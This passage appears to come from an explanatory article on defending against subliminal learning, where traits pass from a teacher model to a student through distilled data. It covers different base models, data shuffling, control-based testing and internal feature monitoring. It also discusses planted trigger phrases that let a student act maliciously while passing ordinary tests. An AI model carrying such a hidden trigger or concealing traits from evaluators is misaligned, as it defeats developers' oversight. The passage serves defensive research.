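Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's should greatly reduce subliminal transfer, as the Nemotron result suggests. A different product name isn't enough, because many models share a base. Blank and colleagues compared two OLMo 3 models from the same family and found that the internal directions behind a trait in one still helped predict the other's text. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text can also help, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that this destroys the signal. Neither changing the teacher nor altering the data in these ways protects against wrong advice or insecure code, where the fault is in the content of the text.

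The developer also has to test the trained student, ideally against a control trained on the same prompts with another teacher's answers. The wolf results show that these tests should include the system prompts used in training. The tests should also cover traits the teacher isn't known to have, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found patterns across traits that a test of the teacher's own trait can miss. Internal measurements can give an earlier warning. In the OpenAI mixtures, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment.

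A planted phrase is the hardest fault to detect, because the student behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the phrase, and random prompts almost never will. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the phrase's effect on the finished model without knowing what it was. During fine-tuning, they added an instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. A developer would still have to suspect such a fault before training and guess roughly what it does.
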